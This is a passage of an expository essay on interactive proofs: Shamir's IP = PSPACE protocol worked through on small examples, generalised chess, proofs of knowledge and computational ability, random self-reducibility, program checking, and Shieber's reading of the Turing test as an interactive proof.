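*Lecture Notes 22* uses the simpler rule a + b for "there is", but a true formula then gives some positive number instead of 1, and this number can have exponentially many digits. The parties must work modulo a prime that does not divide it, or a true formula would look false. With Katz's rule the value is always 0 or 1, so any prime works.

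The natural next step is to remove the quantifiers one at a time, as sum-check removes variables from a sum. The prover would leave x1 free and send the resulting polynomial in x1, and the verifier would combine its values at 0 and 1 using the rule for x1's quantifier.

This fails because the polynomials become too large. Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials that both contain the variables to its left, which can double the degree in those variables. In the example, g has degree 1 in x, but one quantifier turns it into 1 − x + x², which has degree 2. For a formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals each, Katz puts the possible degree at 2^n · 3m. With 100 variables, the verifier would have to read a polynomial with around 10^33 coefficients.

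Shamir got round this by rewriting the formula. He gave the variables fresh names as they passed a "for all", so that no variable passed more than one on the way from its quantifier to the place where the formula used it. Shen found a simpler method in 1992. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing x² by x does not change the value of a polynomial when x is 0 or 1, and the same holds for every higher power. Linearising a polynomial in x means making this replacement everywhere. It turns 1 − x + x² into 1 − x + x, which is just 1. In general, the linearised version of P(x) is the straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

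(1 − x) · P(0) + x · P(1)

If every variable is linearised after every quantifier, no degree can rise above 2 between one linearisation and the next. But the verifier cannot linearise a polynomial it cannot compute, and it cannot trust the prover to do so. The protocol therefore treats each linearisation as another operation in the formula, like the two quantifiers, and removes it in its own round.

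### The protocol on the small example

The prover claims that "for all x there is y such that exactly one of x, y is true" has the value 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101. From the outside in, the operations are "for all x", then linearisation in x, then "there is y". The polynomial g for "exactly one of x, y is true" is already linear in each variable, so it doesn't need to be linearised first.

1. To remove "for all x", the prover sends the linearised polynomial, which is the constant 1. The verifier checks that 1 × 1 = 1 and picks a random number for x, say 5. The new claim is that the linearised polynomial has the value 1 at 5.
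2. To remove the linearisation, the prover sends the polynomial as it was before, 1 − X + X². The verifier computes its values at 0 and 1, which are both 1, and checks that the line through them has the value 1 at 5. It then picks a new number for x to replace the 5, say 7, and gets 1 − 7 + 49 = 43. The new claim is that "there is y" gives 43 when x is 7.
3. To remove "there is y", the prover sends g(7, Y) = 7 − 13Y. The values at 0 and 1 are 7 and −6, and 1 − (1 − 7)(1 + 6) = 43, as claimed. The verifier picks 3 for y and gets 7 − 39 = −32.

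The verifier then computes g(7, 3) itself. This is 7 + 3 − 42 = −32, so it accepts.

The verifier needs a new random number in the second round because its check depends on the polynomial's values at two points, 0 and 1. It cannot confirm those values directly, and following both would double its work in every such round. Instead, it tests the polynomial at one random point, so that it again has one claim to check.

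Suppose that the prover instead claims the value 1 for the false formula "there is x such that for all y exactly one of x, y is true". The true linearised polynomial in x is now 0, which would fail the first check, so the prover sends X, which passes because 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1. The verifier picks 5, and the prover has to defend the value 5 where the true value is 0. The prover sends 3X − 2X² instead of the true X − X². The line through its values at 0 and 1 is X, which equals 5 at 5, so this check passes too. The verifier then picks 7, where the false polynomial equals −77 and the true one −42. The prover sends 7 − 18Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and −11, and their product is −77 as required. The verifier picks 3, gets −47, finds that g(7, 3) is −32, and rejects.

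The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, 0 or 2 in the second, or 0 in the third, because the true and false polynomials agree at those points. The polynomials have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so any lie about this formula succeeds with probability at most 4/101.

For the general protocol with n variables and m clauses, Katz bounds the error by (3mn + n²)/q, where q is the prime. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this is 130,000/q, which is below 1 in 10^33 for a 128-bit prime. The protocol takes more rounds than sum-check does for counting, because each quantifier adds a series of linearisations. It needs n + n(n+1)/2 rounds, so 100 variables take 5,150 rounds instead of 100.

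### Shamir's theorem

Every problem in PSPACE translates into quantified formulas, so every such problem has an interactive proof. Conversely, every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because a polynomial amount of memory is enough to compute how well the best possible prover would do. Together, these results give Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, which states that a problem has an interactive proof with a randomised polynomial-time verifier if and only if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory.

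The interactive proofs in Shamir (1990), *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)*, use only public coins, and an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim. Since every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, this gives another proof that allowing private coins or a chance of rejecting true claims does not enlarge IP.

The definition of an interactive proof only requires proofs of "yes" answers, but the theorem implies that every problem in IP also has interactive proofs for its "no" answers. A computer that solves a problem in polynomial memory can be made to output the opposite answer, so the opposite problem is also in PSPACE, and therefore in IP. For example, a prover can also convince the verifier that White cannot force a win within the limit on moves.

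### The street corner again

Ordinary chess is a single finite game. Nobody knows whether White can force a win, and according to *Solving chess*, an overview of the problem, nobody expects to find out soon. But the question has one fixed answer, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" already solves it. Concepts such as polynomial time and PSPACE are only informative about problems whose inputs can grow. Theorists therefore study chess on n-by-n boards, with more pieces as n grows and any position as the starting point.

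Aaronson points out in *PHYS771 Lecture 16* that the protocol itself still works when n is 8, provided the rules limit the length of the game. The fifty-move rule of tournament chess does this by allowing either player to claim a draw once both have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Pawns can make at most 96 moves (16 pawns with six moves each), and there can be at most 30 captures. A game in which players always claim the draw therefore ends within 127 stretches of fifty moves, or 6,350 moves by each player.

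At 14 bits per move, that makes 177,800 variables for the moves alone, and Katz's version of the protocol would need about 16 billion rounds. At one question per second, the crowd would need 500 years, so the objector has a point about this version. Linearising every variable after every quantifier is wasteful, and a protocol designed for chess could use far fewer rounds, though the crowd would still want computers. The questioning is "short" compared with the number of possible games, which grows exponentially with the number of moves, while the number of rounds grows only as the square of the number of moves.

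On larger boards, whether the theorem applies depends on the limit on moves. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, summarises the results for generalised chess, which is played on an n × n board. If the number of moves may not exceed some polynomial in n, the game is in PSPACE, and Storer showed that it is PSPACE-complete. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, showed that without such a limit the game is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

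The difference arises because the number of positions grows exponentially with board size, and a game may pass through a great many of them before it ends. A formula with one block of variables for each move would then be exponentially long. A computer could still find the winner by listing all positions in a table and working backwards from the checkmates, but the table takes exponential memory. Most theorists believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE. If so, one prover cannot convince a polynomial-time verifier that White wins a game without a limit on moves, although two provers who cannot communicate with each other can.

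The number of possible games is a poor measure of difficulty. Fraenkel later pointed out that a moderately sized game of nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess and yet is easy to play perfectly. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below another, and always tries to leave an even number of ones in every column. Chess on the ordinary board may also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. The objector showed that the crowd cannot test every game, but that alone does not rule out a short written proof.

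### What the prover has to compute

If the man simply played and won, the audience would learn only that he plays better than they do, a point Aaronson makes about a similar visitor, an alien. The interactive proof establishes that White has a winning strategy, but it does not show the crowd any good moves or settle whether the man would play well from every position.

Unlike chess, the protocol also requires the prover to answer questions that do not correspond to any position on the board. The verifier replaces the bits that describe a move with numbers such as 5 and 7, which do not represent moves. Someone who could judge every real position perfectly would know the polynomials' values only where all variables are 0 or 1, and those values do not determine the answers. In the small example, such a judge knows that the second player wins whether x is 0 or 1. The polynomials 1 and 1 − x +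 x² are both consistent with this, but at x = 7 the first equals 1 and the second equals 43.

Once White has found one winning move, White can ignore the others, because 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) is 1 whenever a is 1, whatever b is. When neither a nor b is 1, both affect the result, so the prover needs a value for every move, including the bad ones. Skill on the ordinary board isn't enough to find these values, but perfect judgement on boards of every size would be, because generalised chess with a limit on moves is PSPACE-complete. Each digit of each coefficient the prover needs is the answer to a question in PSPACE, so the prover can translate it into a question about who wins from some position, usually on a much larger board.

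The honest prover in the textbook proof works through all the possibilities, which takes exponential time. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) say this is why hardly anyone uses such protocols to check the output of automated reasoning tools. Those tools contain bugs, so their output needs checking, but the conventional certificates they produce can be enormous, with some proofs that a formula has no solution running to petabytes.

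Couillard and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, a widely used data structure that stores a logical function compactly by merging cases that turn out the same. They showed that the diagrams a solver already builds represent the linearised polynomials, and that intermediate steps in building them represent the polynomials of degree 2. The prover therefore gets the polynomials without extra computation and only has to evaluate them at the verifier's numbers. The running time of their program, blic, is proportional to that of the ordinary algorithm. On standard benchmarks, blic was competitive with leading solvers for quantified formulas, while the verifier's running time was negligible and the chance of error was at most 1 in 10^10.

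Their protocol can also verify the number of solutions. Setting every variable in a linearised polynomial to 1/2 gives the average of its values over all assignments of zeros and ones. For x + y − 2xy this gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, so half of the four assignments make exactly one variable true. The prover can therefore prove a count by proving the polynomial's value at this one point. In modular arithmetic, 1/2 means the number that gives 1 when doubled, which is 51 modulo 101.

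The honest prover still takes exponential time in the worst case, because the diagrams can grow exponentially large. Couillard and colleagues note that no honest prover for all of PSPACE can avoid this unless P = PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

### A gap that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they are equal, Shamir's theorem still holds, but the crowd could work out the winner of any game with a polynomial limit on moves without the man's help. In the fable, the man has a power that the crowd lacks, but for these games that is still a conjecture.

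The same applies to the comparison with written proofs. If NP were equal to PSPACE, every claim that an interactive proof can establish would have a short certificate. In the fable, Aaronson first writes that a man who lectured a silent audience would need longer than the age of the universe to prove that he is unbeatable, then corrects himself to say that theorists conjecture this.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly indirect. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of these three containments must be strict, but no one has proved that any particular one is. Most theorists believe all three are. Aaronson considers P ≠ PSPACE especially secure because it would follow from P ≠ NP, which nearly everyone in the field assumes.

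Generalised chess with no limit on moves is complete for EXPTIME, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but one prover is believed not to be enough for this version. One prover is enough for the version with limited moves, though it is only conjectured that this version has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The most recent progress is small relative to the question. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be simulated using only about √(t log t) memory. The best earlier result, from 1975, needed t/log t. For a computation of a trillion steps, up to a constant factor, the new bound is in the millions and the old one is in the tens of billions.

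Williams's method, which simulates t steps of computation using roughly √t memory, also shows that some problems require a lot of time. Suppose that a computer could solve every problem that needs s cells of memory in about s^1.9 steps. Williams's method would then solve all of them with roughly s^0.95 cells. This is impossible, because more memory allows a computer to solve more problems. The same argument works for any exponent below 2, so some problems solvable in memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps. Williams reports that the best previous bounds of this kind for general models were about n log n. To separate P from PSPACE, one would have to show that some problem solvable in this much memory cannot be solved in n^k steps for any fixed k. Williams notes that this would follow if the square root in his result could be improved to every smaller positive power of t.

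Arithmetisation seemed promising for such questions because it had overcome the black-box evidence against interactive proofs. In a later note to his lecture, Aaronson reports that he and Avi Wigderson found a formal reason why these techniques are too weak to prove P ≠ NP and other basic conjectures.

### Why the conversation has to be long

Like sum-check, the protocol for quantified formulas uses more rounds as the formula grows. With a fixed number of rounds, the verifier would probably be much weaker. Aaronson notes that any fixed number of rounds gives the same class of problems as a single round, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. Theorists call this class AM, after Arthur and Merlin.

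A longer public-coin protocol can be shortened by letting the prover see the verifier's next random challenge before sending its own message. This normally helps a dishonest prover, who can fit the message to the challenge. The verifier compensates by sending many independent challenges at once, and the same message must survive all of them. If the message has 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 possible messages. With enough challenges, the chance that any given false message survives them all is far below 1 in 2^1000, so most likely none does. The two messages can then be swapped, which makes the exchange one step shorter. Each swap multiplies the length of the messages by a polynomial factor. After ten swaps the length is still polynomial, but if the number of rounds grows with the input, the messages become longer than any polynomial.

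A single exchange differs little from a written proof. Suppose a protocol in AM has been repeated until its error on any false claim is below 1 in 4^n. There are only 2^n inputs of length n, so the chance that a random series of coin tosses fails on any of them is below 1 in 2^n. At least one series must therefore work for all of them. If the verifier were given that series in advance, it would no longer need coins, and the prover's reply would be a certificate that anyone with the series could check.

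If AM contained all of co-NP, every formula without a solution would have such a certificate. "No" answers would then be roughly as easy to certify as "yes" answers, which is why constant-round proofs for co-NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Each level of the hierarchy corresponds to formulas whose quantifiers switch between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times, with any number of variables between switches. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, any game with a fixed number of such turns, whether ten or a thousand, would translate into an equivalent game with two.

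In the longer protocols, the verifier's coin tosses can't be published in advance, because the prover could use them to cheat. In the small example, a dishonest prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could send a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at 5, and answer honestly from then on. If a prover could convince the verifier of a winning strategy in ten exchanges, whatever the size of the board, then all of PSPACE would be contained in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

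## Proving an ability rather than a statement

In Aaronson's fable, the man on the street corner can prove that White wins from the opening position without showing that he would play well from any other. A commenter objected that a god should be able to play perfectly from any position.

A prover may want to show that a statement is true, that it knows a particular secret, or that it can solve any problem of a given kind. For example, "this 600-digit number is not prime" is a statement, and a computer can quickly check it without finding any factors. Someone who made the number by multiplying two primes knows a secret, which is those two primes. Being able to factor any number of that length is an ability, and anyone who has it can break a widely used form of encryption.

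A prover's correct answers can be evidence that a statement is true without being evidence that the prover has a general ability. Consider the game in which a prover has to say which of two graphs the verifier has shuffled. Twenty correct answers about the hexagon and the two triangles show that those two graphs differ. But a prover could give all twenty by starting at point 1 and counting the steps until it gets back there, which is no help with most other pairs of graphs. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994) describes this game but goes too far in concluding that a prover who answers correctly n times has an algorithm for matching graphs, except with probability 1 in 2^n.

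### Knowing a secret

Cryptographers define a prover's knowledge without examining its internal workings. The definition uses a procedure called an extractor, which can run the prover, save its state, and restart it from that state any number of times. The prover knows a secret if the extractor can compute the secret from the prover's responses in these runs.

A prover might show that it knows the factors of 55 by taking square roots modulo 55. The verifier picks a number, say 2, and sends its square, 4. The prover replies with one of the four square roots of 4, which are 2, 13, 42 and 53. It cannot tell which one the verifier squared, so half the time it replies with 13 or 42. The difference between 13 and 2 is 11, a factor of 55, and the difference between 42 and 2 is 40, which shares the factor 5 with 55. Anyone who can take square roots modulo 55 can therefore also find its factors.

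This convinces the verifier but may also give away the secret. Tompa and Woll found a way for the prover to show that it knows a root without revealing it, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990) starts from their method. Suppose the root is 13. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends its square, 9. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either the 3 or the product 3 × 13 = 39. It checks the 3 by squaring it, and the 39 by confirming that 39² and 9 × 4 are both 36 modulo 55. A prover who doesn't know a root can prepare for only one of the two questions, so it fails half the time.

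An honest prover's reply to either question is a random number, so the verifier learns nothing about the 13. The extractor learns it by asking one question, returning the prover to its earlier state, asking the other question, and dividing 39 by 3. A verifier in a real conversation cannot do this because it cannot return the prover to an earlier state.

### Showing that a machine can factor

Yung imagines that the American National Security Agency announces an efficient factoring algorithm. Cryptographers would want to see it, and the agency would want to keep it secret. The agency might not even have an algorithm to show, only a machine that takes in numbers and returns their factors. The protocol Yung presented in 1989 lets the holder of such a machine prove that it works:

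1. The verifier makes a large random number whose factors it knows and sends it.
2. The verifier proves that it knows the factors, without revealing them.
3. The prover proves that it knows the factors, also without revealing them.

The prover and verifier repeat this with fresh numbers. A prover who can factor at most half of such numbers has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. The second step protects the prover. Without it, the verifier could send a number from somebody else's encryption key and use the session to learn something about its factors.

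Yung had two uses in mind. Someone who has broken a code could warn its users without telling criminals how to break it, and a dealer could demonstrate a decryption machine without letting a customer use the demonstration to decrypt messages for free.

The protocol assumes that factoring is hard on average, meaning that no ordinary computer can factor even half of the verifier's numbers once they are long enough. Under this assumption, a prover who passes must have something that ordinary computers lack. If someone published a fast factoring algorithm, anyone could pass.

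### Ability as something others can use

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *Proving Computational Ability*, which they did not publish until 2011, dropped the assumption of hardness. They define a proof of ability for any problem, easy or hard, together with a probability distribution from which the instances come. A protocol proves the ability to solve the problem, with error k, if it meets two conditions:

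- Some prover always makes the verifier accept.
- There is an extractor that works with every prover whose chance p of passing is above k. Using that prover as a black box, it solves the problem in an expected number of steps of at most n^c/(p − k), where n is the length of the input and c is a constant.

The time allowed depends on how reliably the prover passes. If k is 0, the extractor must work in polynomial time with a prover that always passes, but it may take a thousand times as long to get a solution from one that passes once in a thousand attempts. As the prover's probability of passing, p, approaches k, the allowed time grows without limit, and the definition guarantees nothing for provers at or below k. The definition also does not specify how the prover finds its answers. If anyone with access to the prover can use it to solve the problem, then the prover and a modest amount of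 extra computation together form a solver.

Their first example uses a one-way permutation, a rule that rearranges the strings of a given length and is easy to apply but hard to reverse. Cubing modulo 55 is a permutation, because each number from 0 to 54 is the cube of exactly one number in that range. It is easy to reverse, since anyone can write out a table of all 55 cubes. For a suitable 600-digit modulus, nobody has published a fast way to find cube roots without knowing the modulus's factors.

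The verifier picks a random number, say 18, and asks for its cube root modulo 55. The prover answers 17, and the verifier checks that 17³ = 4,913, which is 18 modulo 55. A simple extractor asks the prover for the root of one random number after another until it gets a correct answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the extractor needs 1/p attempts on average, and the protocol is a proof of ability with error 0.

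A prover that passes 1 per cent of the time might always find the roots of 1 per cent of numbers and never find any others, or it might find the root of any number in 1 per cent of its attempts. The simple extractor works with both kinds because the definition lets it skip a number and draw another. But the first kind is very likely to be useless to somebody who needs the root of one particular number.

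Bellare and Goldreich therefore also define a strong version, in which the extractor has to solve the instance it receives. To prove this kind of ability for n-bit strings, their verifier sends 2n random strings and asks the prover to invert all of them. With strings of 100 bits, a prover who could invert only half of all strings would pass with probability 1 in 2^200. If a prover passes much more often than that, the list must have at least one position, out of 200, where the prover helps invert at least half of all strings. The extractor puts a given string in that position, fills the others with fresh random strings, and asks the prover repeatedly. It cannot invert every string this way, but it can almost certainly invert at least one in a batch of 200 random strings.

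### Who chooses the questions

All these results apply to instances drawn from the verifier's distribution. Suppose a verifier tests factoring by picking random whole numbers and asking for any factor. Half of the numbers are even, so a prover who can only divide by 2 passes half the time. The extractor turns this prover into a machine that finds a factor of some random number, which is the only ability the test establishes. Cryptographers use products of two large primes because those seem to be the hard cases.

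Bellare and Goldreich think this dependence on the distribution is unavoidable. They show that one verifier and one extractor can serve for every distribution, provided both can draw samples from it, but the conclusion is still about the distribution that supplied the samples. If the distribution always produces the same instance, a proof of ability is a proof of knowledge of that instance's solution, so proofs of knowledge are a special case of proofs of ability.

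For some problems, anyone who can solve random instances can solve every instance. Suppose a prover can find the cube roots of random numbers modulo 55, and somebody needs the cube root of 2. They pick a random number, say 4, whose cube is 64, or 9 modulo 55. They multiply 2 by 9 and ask the prover for the cube root of the result, 18. The prover answers 17. Dividing 17 by 4 modulo 55 gives 18, because 4 × 18 = 72, which is 17 modulo 55. The cube root of 2 is therefore 18, and cubing it confirms this, since 18³ is 5,832, which is 2 modulo 55. The prover saw only a random number, so it could not have known that the root of 2 was wanted. Wrong answers are easy to detect, so even a prover that succeeds on only 1 per cent of numbers will reveal the root after about a hundred attempts.

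This property is called random self-reducibility. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* defines it for problems in general. A problem is random self-reducible if a polynomial-time procedure can work out the answer to any instance from the answers to several random instances, where the distribution of each random instance depends only on the length of the original. The random instances may be related to one another, as they are in Lipton's method for the permanent.

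The same method works for any polynomial of low degree. Take g(x, y) = x + y − 2xy modulo 101, and suppose somebody wants g(1, 0) from a prover who is right about most pairs of numbers. They pick a random direction, say (4, 9), and ask about three points on the line that starts at (1, 0) and runs in that direction:

| Steps from (1, 0) | Point | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 9) | 25 |
| 2 | (9, 18) | 6 |
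| 3 | (13, 27) | 45 |

Along the line, g is a polynomial of degree 2 in the number of steps, so three values determine it. Its value at step 0 is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 75 − 18 + 45 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101, the correct value of g(1, 0). Each point is equally likely to be any pair of numbers, so if the prover is wrong on 1 per cent of pairs, all three answers are right at least 97 per cent of the time.

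### Mastery of a board game

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that every PSPACE-complete problem is random self-reducible. Their proof constructs a polynomial in n variables that gives the correct answer for every n-bit input when the variables are set to the input's bits. Its value for any input can then be computed from its values at n + 1 random points, as in the example. A computer can find the value at each point with a polynomial amount of memory, so each digit of that value is the answer to a question in PSPACE. Because the original problem is PSPACE-complete, that question can be translated into an instance of it.

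The commenter on the fable suggested using this result to test the man's mastery of a game. The crowd takes a PSPACE-complete game, such as draughts on n × n boards with a limit on moves, and samples positions from the distribution that the theorem supplies. The man says who wins each position and gives an interactive proof of his answer, because the crowd cannot check it alone. If he is right about nearly all of the samples, his judgement can be used to determine the winner of any position. Anyone who can determine the winner of any position can also play perfectly, by choosing a move that leads to a won position whenever there is one.

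This works only if the man is right very often. If the procedure asks 1,000 questions about each position, he can err on at most one sampled position in 4,000 if all 1,000 answers are to be right three quarters of the time. The crowd needs to test him on about 40,000 samples, because a man with a higher error rate would answer all of them correctly less than once in 22,000 attempts. The sampled positions would also look nothing like ordinary play. They encode questions about polynomials, usually on much larger boards, so a test on positions from real games would not give the same guarantee.

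The theorem also covers EXPTIME-complete problems, but one prover is probably not enough to prove the answers correct. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that if the procedure has to ask all its questions at once, no NP-complete problem (seating the feuding guests is one) is random self-reducible unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

Their argument is itself an interactive proof. Suppose the seating problem had such a procedure. A prover could then convince the host that no acceptable plan exists. The host runs the procedure many times, and the prover says which of the random instances have a plan, supplying the plan whenever it says yes. The prover cannot falsely say yes, because it would have no plan to show. It could falsely say no, but if the host knows in advance what share of random instances have a plan, the host would notice too many false answers because there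 would be too few plans. The host could verify a "no" answer in a short conversation, which theorists do not expect to be possible. The result rules out the most natural way of getting from success on random instances to success on all of them, though it does not prove that hard seating problems are harder than random ones. Feigenbaum and Fortnow extended it to procedures with about log n rounds of questions, and left open the case of more rounds.

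### Asking a program about its own output

Programmers face a more modest version of the same problem when they only need to know whether a program is right about the input they have just given it. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) proposes checking the output by running the program on further inputs. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker almost always accepts the output. If the output is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault, whatever the program does on other inputs. If the output is right but the program fails elsewhere, either result is acceptable.

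Suppose a program for matching graphs outputs that two graphs do not match. The checker then plays the game with the shuffled graphs, asking the program in each round whether the shuffled graph matches the first one. If the program's output was wrong, each round has a one-half chance of exposing the error.

If the program reports that the graphs match, the checker uses it to find the renumbering. The checker marks point 1 of the first graph, for example by attaching a long tail of extra points. It then marks points of the second graph in the same way, one at a time, until the program reports that the marked graphs match. It repeats this for each remaining point, using a different tail each time. For graphs with six points, this takes at most 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 questions. Once the renumbering is complete, the checker tests it directly. If the checker can't complete a renumbering, or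 the one it has is wrong, the program's answers are inconsistent.

The program being checked acts as the prover, but it can only answer instances of the problem it is meant to solve. A checker therefore needs a protocol in which the ability to solve that problem is enough to prove the answers, whereas an ordinary interactive proof allows the honest prover unlimited power. The protocol for quantified formulas meets this requirement. Unlike an ordinary verifier, the checker may assume that the program is a fixed function whose answers do not depend on earlier questions.

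A checker for an NP-complete problem would have to confirm "no" answers with the help of a program that can only solve problems in NP. Feigenbaum and Fortnow call the existence of such checkers one of the most important open questions in the area. All the checkers they knew of for complete problems use random self-reductions, so their negative result implies that a checker for NP-complete problems would need very different techniques.

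### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge converses in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) argues that a machine that passes has proved a general capacity to converse sensibly. He presents this as an analogy and does not claim that the test fits the mathematical definition of an interactive proof.

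*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) answers an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could say at any point in a conversation of up to an hour, with the replies modelled on those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. The machine would pass any test of that length by looking up its replies, and in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The paper traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. If Block is right, intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies, which conversation alone seems unable to reveal.

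Shieber's reply starts with sampling. Say that a machine has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge samples k conversations at random and passes the machine if at least three quarters go well. A machine without the capacity passes with probability at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300 conversations Shieber gives 1 in 10^10. His formula gives only about 1 in 10^8, but a sharper standard bound gives less than 1 in 10^16, so his conclusion holds.)

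The next step is to show that no table could have this capacity. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit the judge contributes, and a table that covers only half of them needs as many entries as a full table for conversations one bit shorter. Shieber estimates from physics that the accessible universe can store at most 10^184 bits, and he rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. That is about 2^664, so a judge who contributes around 670 bits can say more different things than the table could have entries. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character of English, 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the capacity estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, about 800 words would be enough.

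Both steps are necessary. A machine could easily store replies to the thousand conversations the judge holds, so the argument depends on random sampling, which lets the judge draw conclusions about conversations that never took place.

The calculation is convincing against a complete table, but its assumption about sampling is weaker. Nobody knows how to draw a conversation uniformly from everything a person might say, and human judges do not try to. Shieber points out that a judge who builds new questions on earlier answers may catch a weak machine sooner. A judge who keeps to a few familiar topics makes a weak machine harder to catch, because the test covers only those topics. Shieber discusses this case as the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to what the programmers have prepared and the transcript impresses anyone who was not there.

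Shieber also recognises that he has only rebutted Block's argument, and has not shown that everything that converses well without a giant table is intelligent. Ruling out memorisation still leaves many possible programs, and a philosopher who thinks that no program can understand anything will not be persuaded by the fact that the universe is too small to hold the table.

Bradford and Wollowski had earlier tried to derive conclusions about the Turing test from the theory of interactive proofs. They show that if human intelligence includes machine intelligence and cannot be simulated by any bounded machine, the test can distinguish humans from machines with arbitrarily high probability. Most people who doubt the conclusion would also doubt these assumptions, which are so strong that Shieber finds it hard to say what the result shows.

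The ability may also belong to somebody else. Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves to the other board. In the same way, a machine that cannot hold a conversation could pass a Turing test by forwarding the judge's questions to a person. Yung's definition allows this, since the prover only needs access to a factoring machine. The verifier learns that the prover can get numbers factored, which may no longer be true once the owner takes the machine back.

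### Why failure proves so little

Suppose the man instead claims to be bad at chess, and loses every game for a year. A strong player can make any move a weak player would make, so the losses do not prove his claim. The same holds for any test based on questions and answers. A prover that has an ability can run the program of one that lacks it and give the same answers with the same probabilities, so no verifier can tell the two apart, however many questions it asks.

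A prover that pretends to lack an ability can still be caught if it is careless. In the game with the shuffled graphs, a prover that cannot tell the graphs apart is right about half the time. A prover that gives twenty wrong answers in a row has almost certainly recognised the graph each time and named the other one. To hide its ability, it has to be wrong about half the time, which it can do by choosing each answer with a coin toss.

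Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on the prover's ability, but failing it does not set an upper bound. Shieber calculates that a machine that converses as well as people will very rarely fail by bad luck, but the calculation assumes that the machine answers as well as it can. According to Shieber, Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not as necessary.

An upper bound on the prover's ability has to come from outside the protocol, such as from a known limit on the prover's memory or a mathematical proof that no fast method exists. No such proof is known for factoring. Yung's protocol relies on the assumption that ordinary computers cannot do a certain task, but the protocol cannot test that assumption.

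These tests also don't show what the prover intends. Someone who passes Yung's test may plan to warn the users of a broken code or to read their messages, and the conversation would be the same in both cases. Yung expected the users to change their code, which is sensible whatever the prover intends. The extractor can use the prover's ability because the definition treats the prover as a black box that answers every question, but a real prover can answer every question in the test and then refuse the next one.

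## Claims too strong for one prover: the halting problem and multiple provers

Suppose another visitor comes to the street corner and claims that his device can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and a device that solved it would settle many open questions in mathematics. For example, a short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

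Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping if it is "stops". The visitor would therefore like to prove that his device does something no computer can do.

### Working out the best prover's answers

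The easier half of Shamir's theorem limits what a single prover can prove, because it states that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Its proof gives a method for calculating the highest probability with which any prover can make a given verifier accept.

*Lecture Notes 22* arranges all the possible conversations in a tree that branches at every message. For each complete conversation, at the end of a branch, a computer goes through all the ways the verifier's coins could fall and counts those that would make the verifier send its messages in that conversation and then accept. The computer then works back to the start of the tree. Where the prover sends a message, it keeps the highest count among the branches, because the best prover would choose that branch. Where the verifier sends one, it adds up the counts, because the coins decide which branch the conversation takes.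 Dividing the count at the start by the number of ways the coins can fall gives the best prover's chance of making the verifier accept.

In one round of the graph game, the verifier picks one of two six-point graphs, A or B, and one of 720 ways to shuffle its points, which makes 1,440 equally likely outcomes. If both graphs are hexagons, the prover sees one of 60 hexagons with numbered points, each of which comes from 12 shuffles of A and 12 of B. Either answer is right in 12 outcomes, so the computer counts 12 for each hexagon. The total is 60 × 12 = 720 out of 1,440, so the best prover succeeds with probability 1/2. If B is a pair of triangles, the answer "A" is right in all 12 outcomes that produce a given hexagon, and "B" is right in all 72 that produce a given pair of triangles. The total is then 60 × 12 + 10 × 72 = 1,440, so the best prover always succeeds.

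More rounds require more steps backwards. In the sum-check example, these steps give the 3.9 per cent chance of success for a prover that claims 5 solutions instead of 4. That example has 101^10 possible conversations, or about 10^20, but the computer can follow one branch at a time and store only the current conversation and a running count for each message in it. A polynomial-time verifier can only send and read a polynomial amount of text, so the stored data fits in polynomial memory. The claim is true if the best prover's chance of success is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

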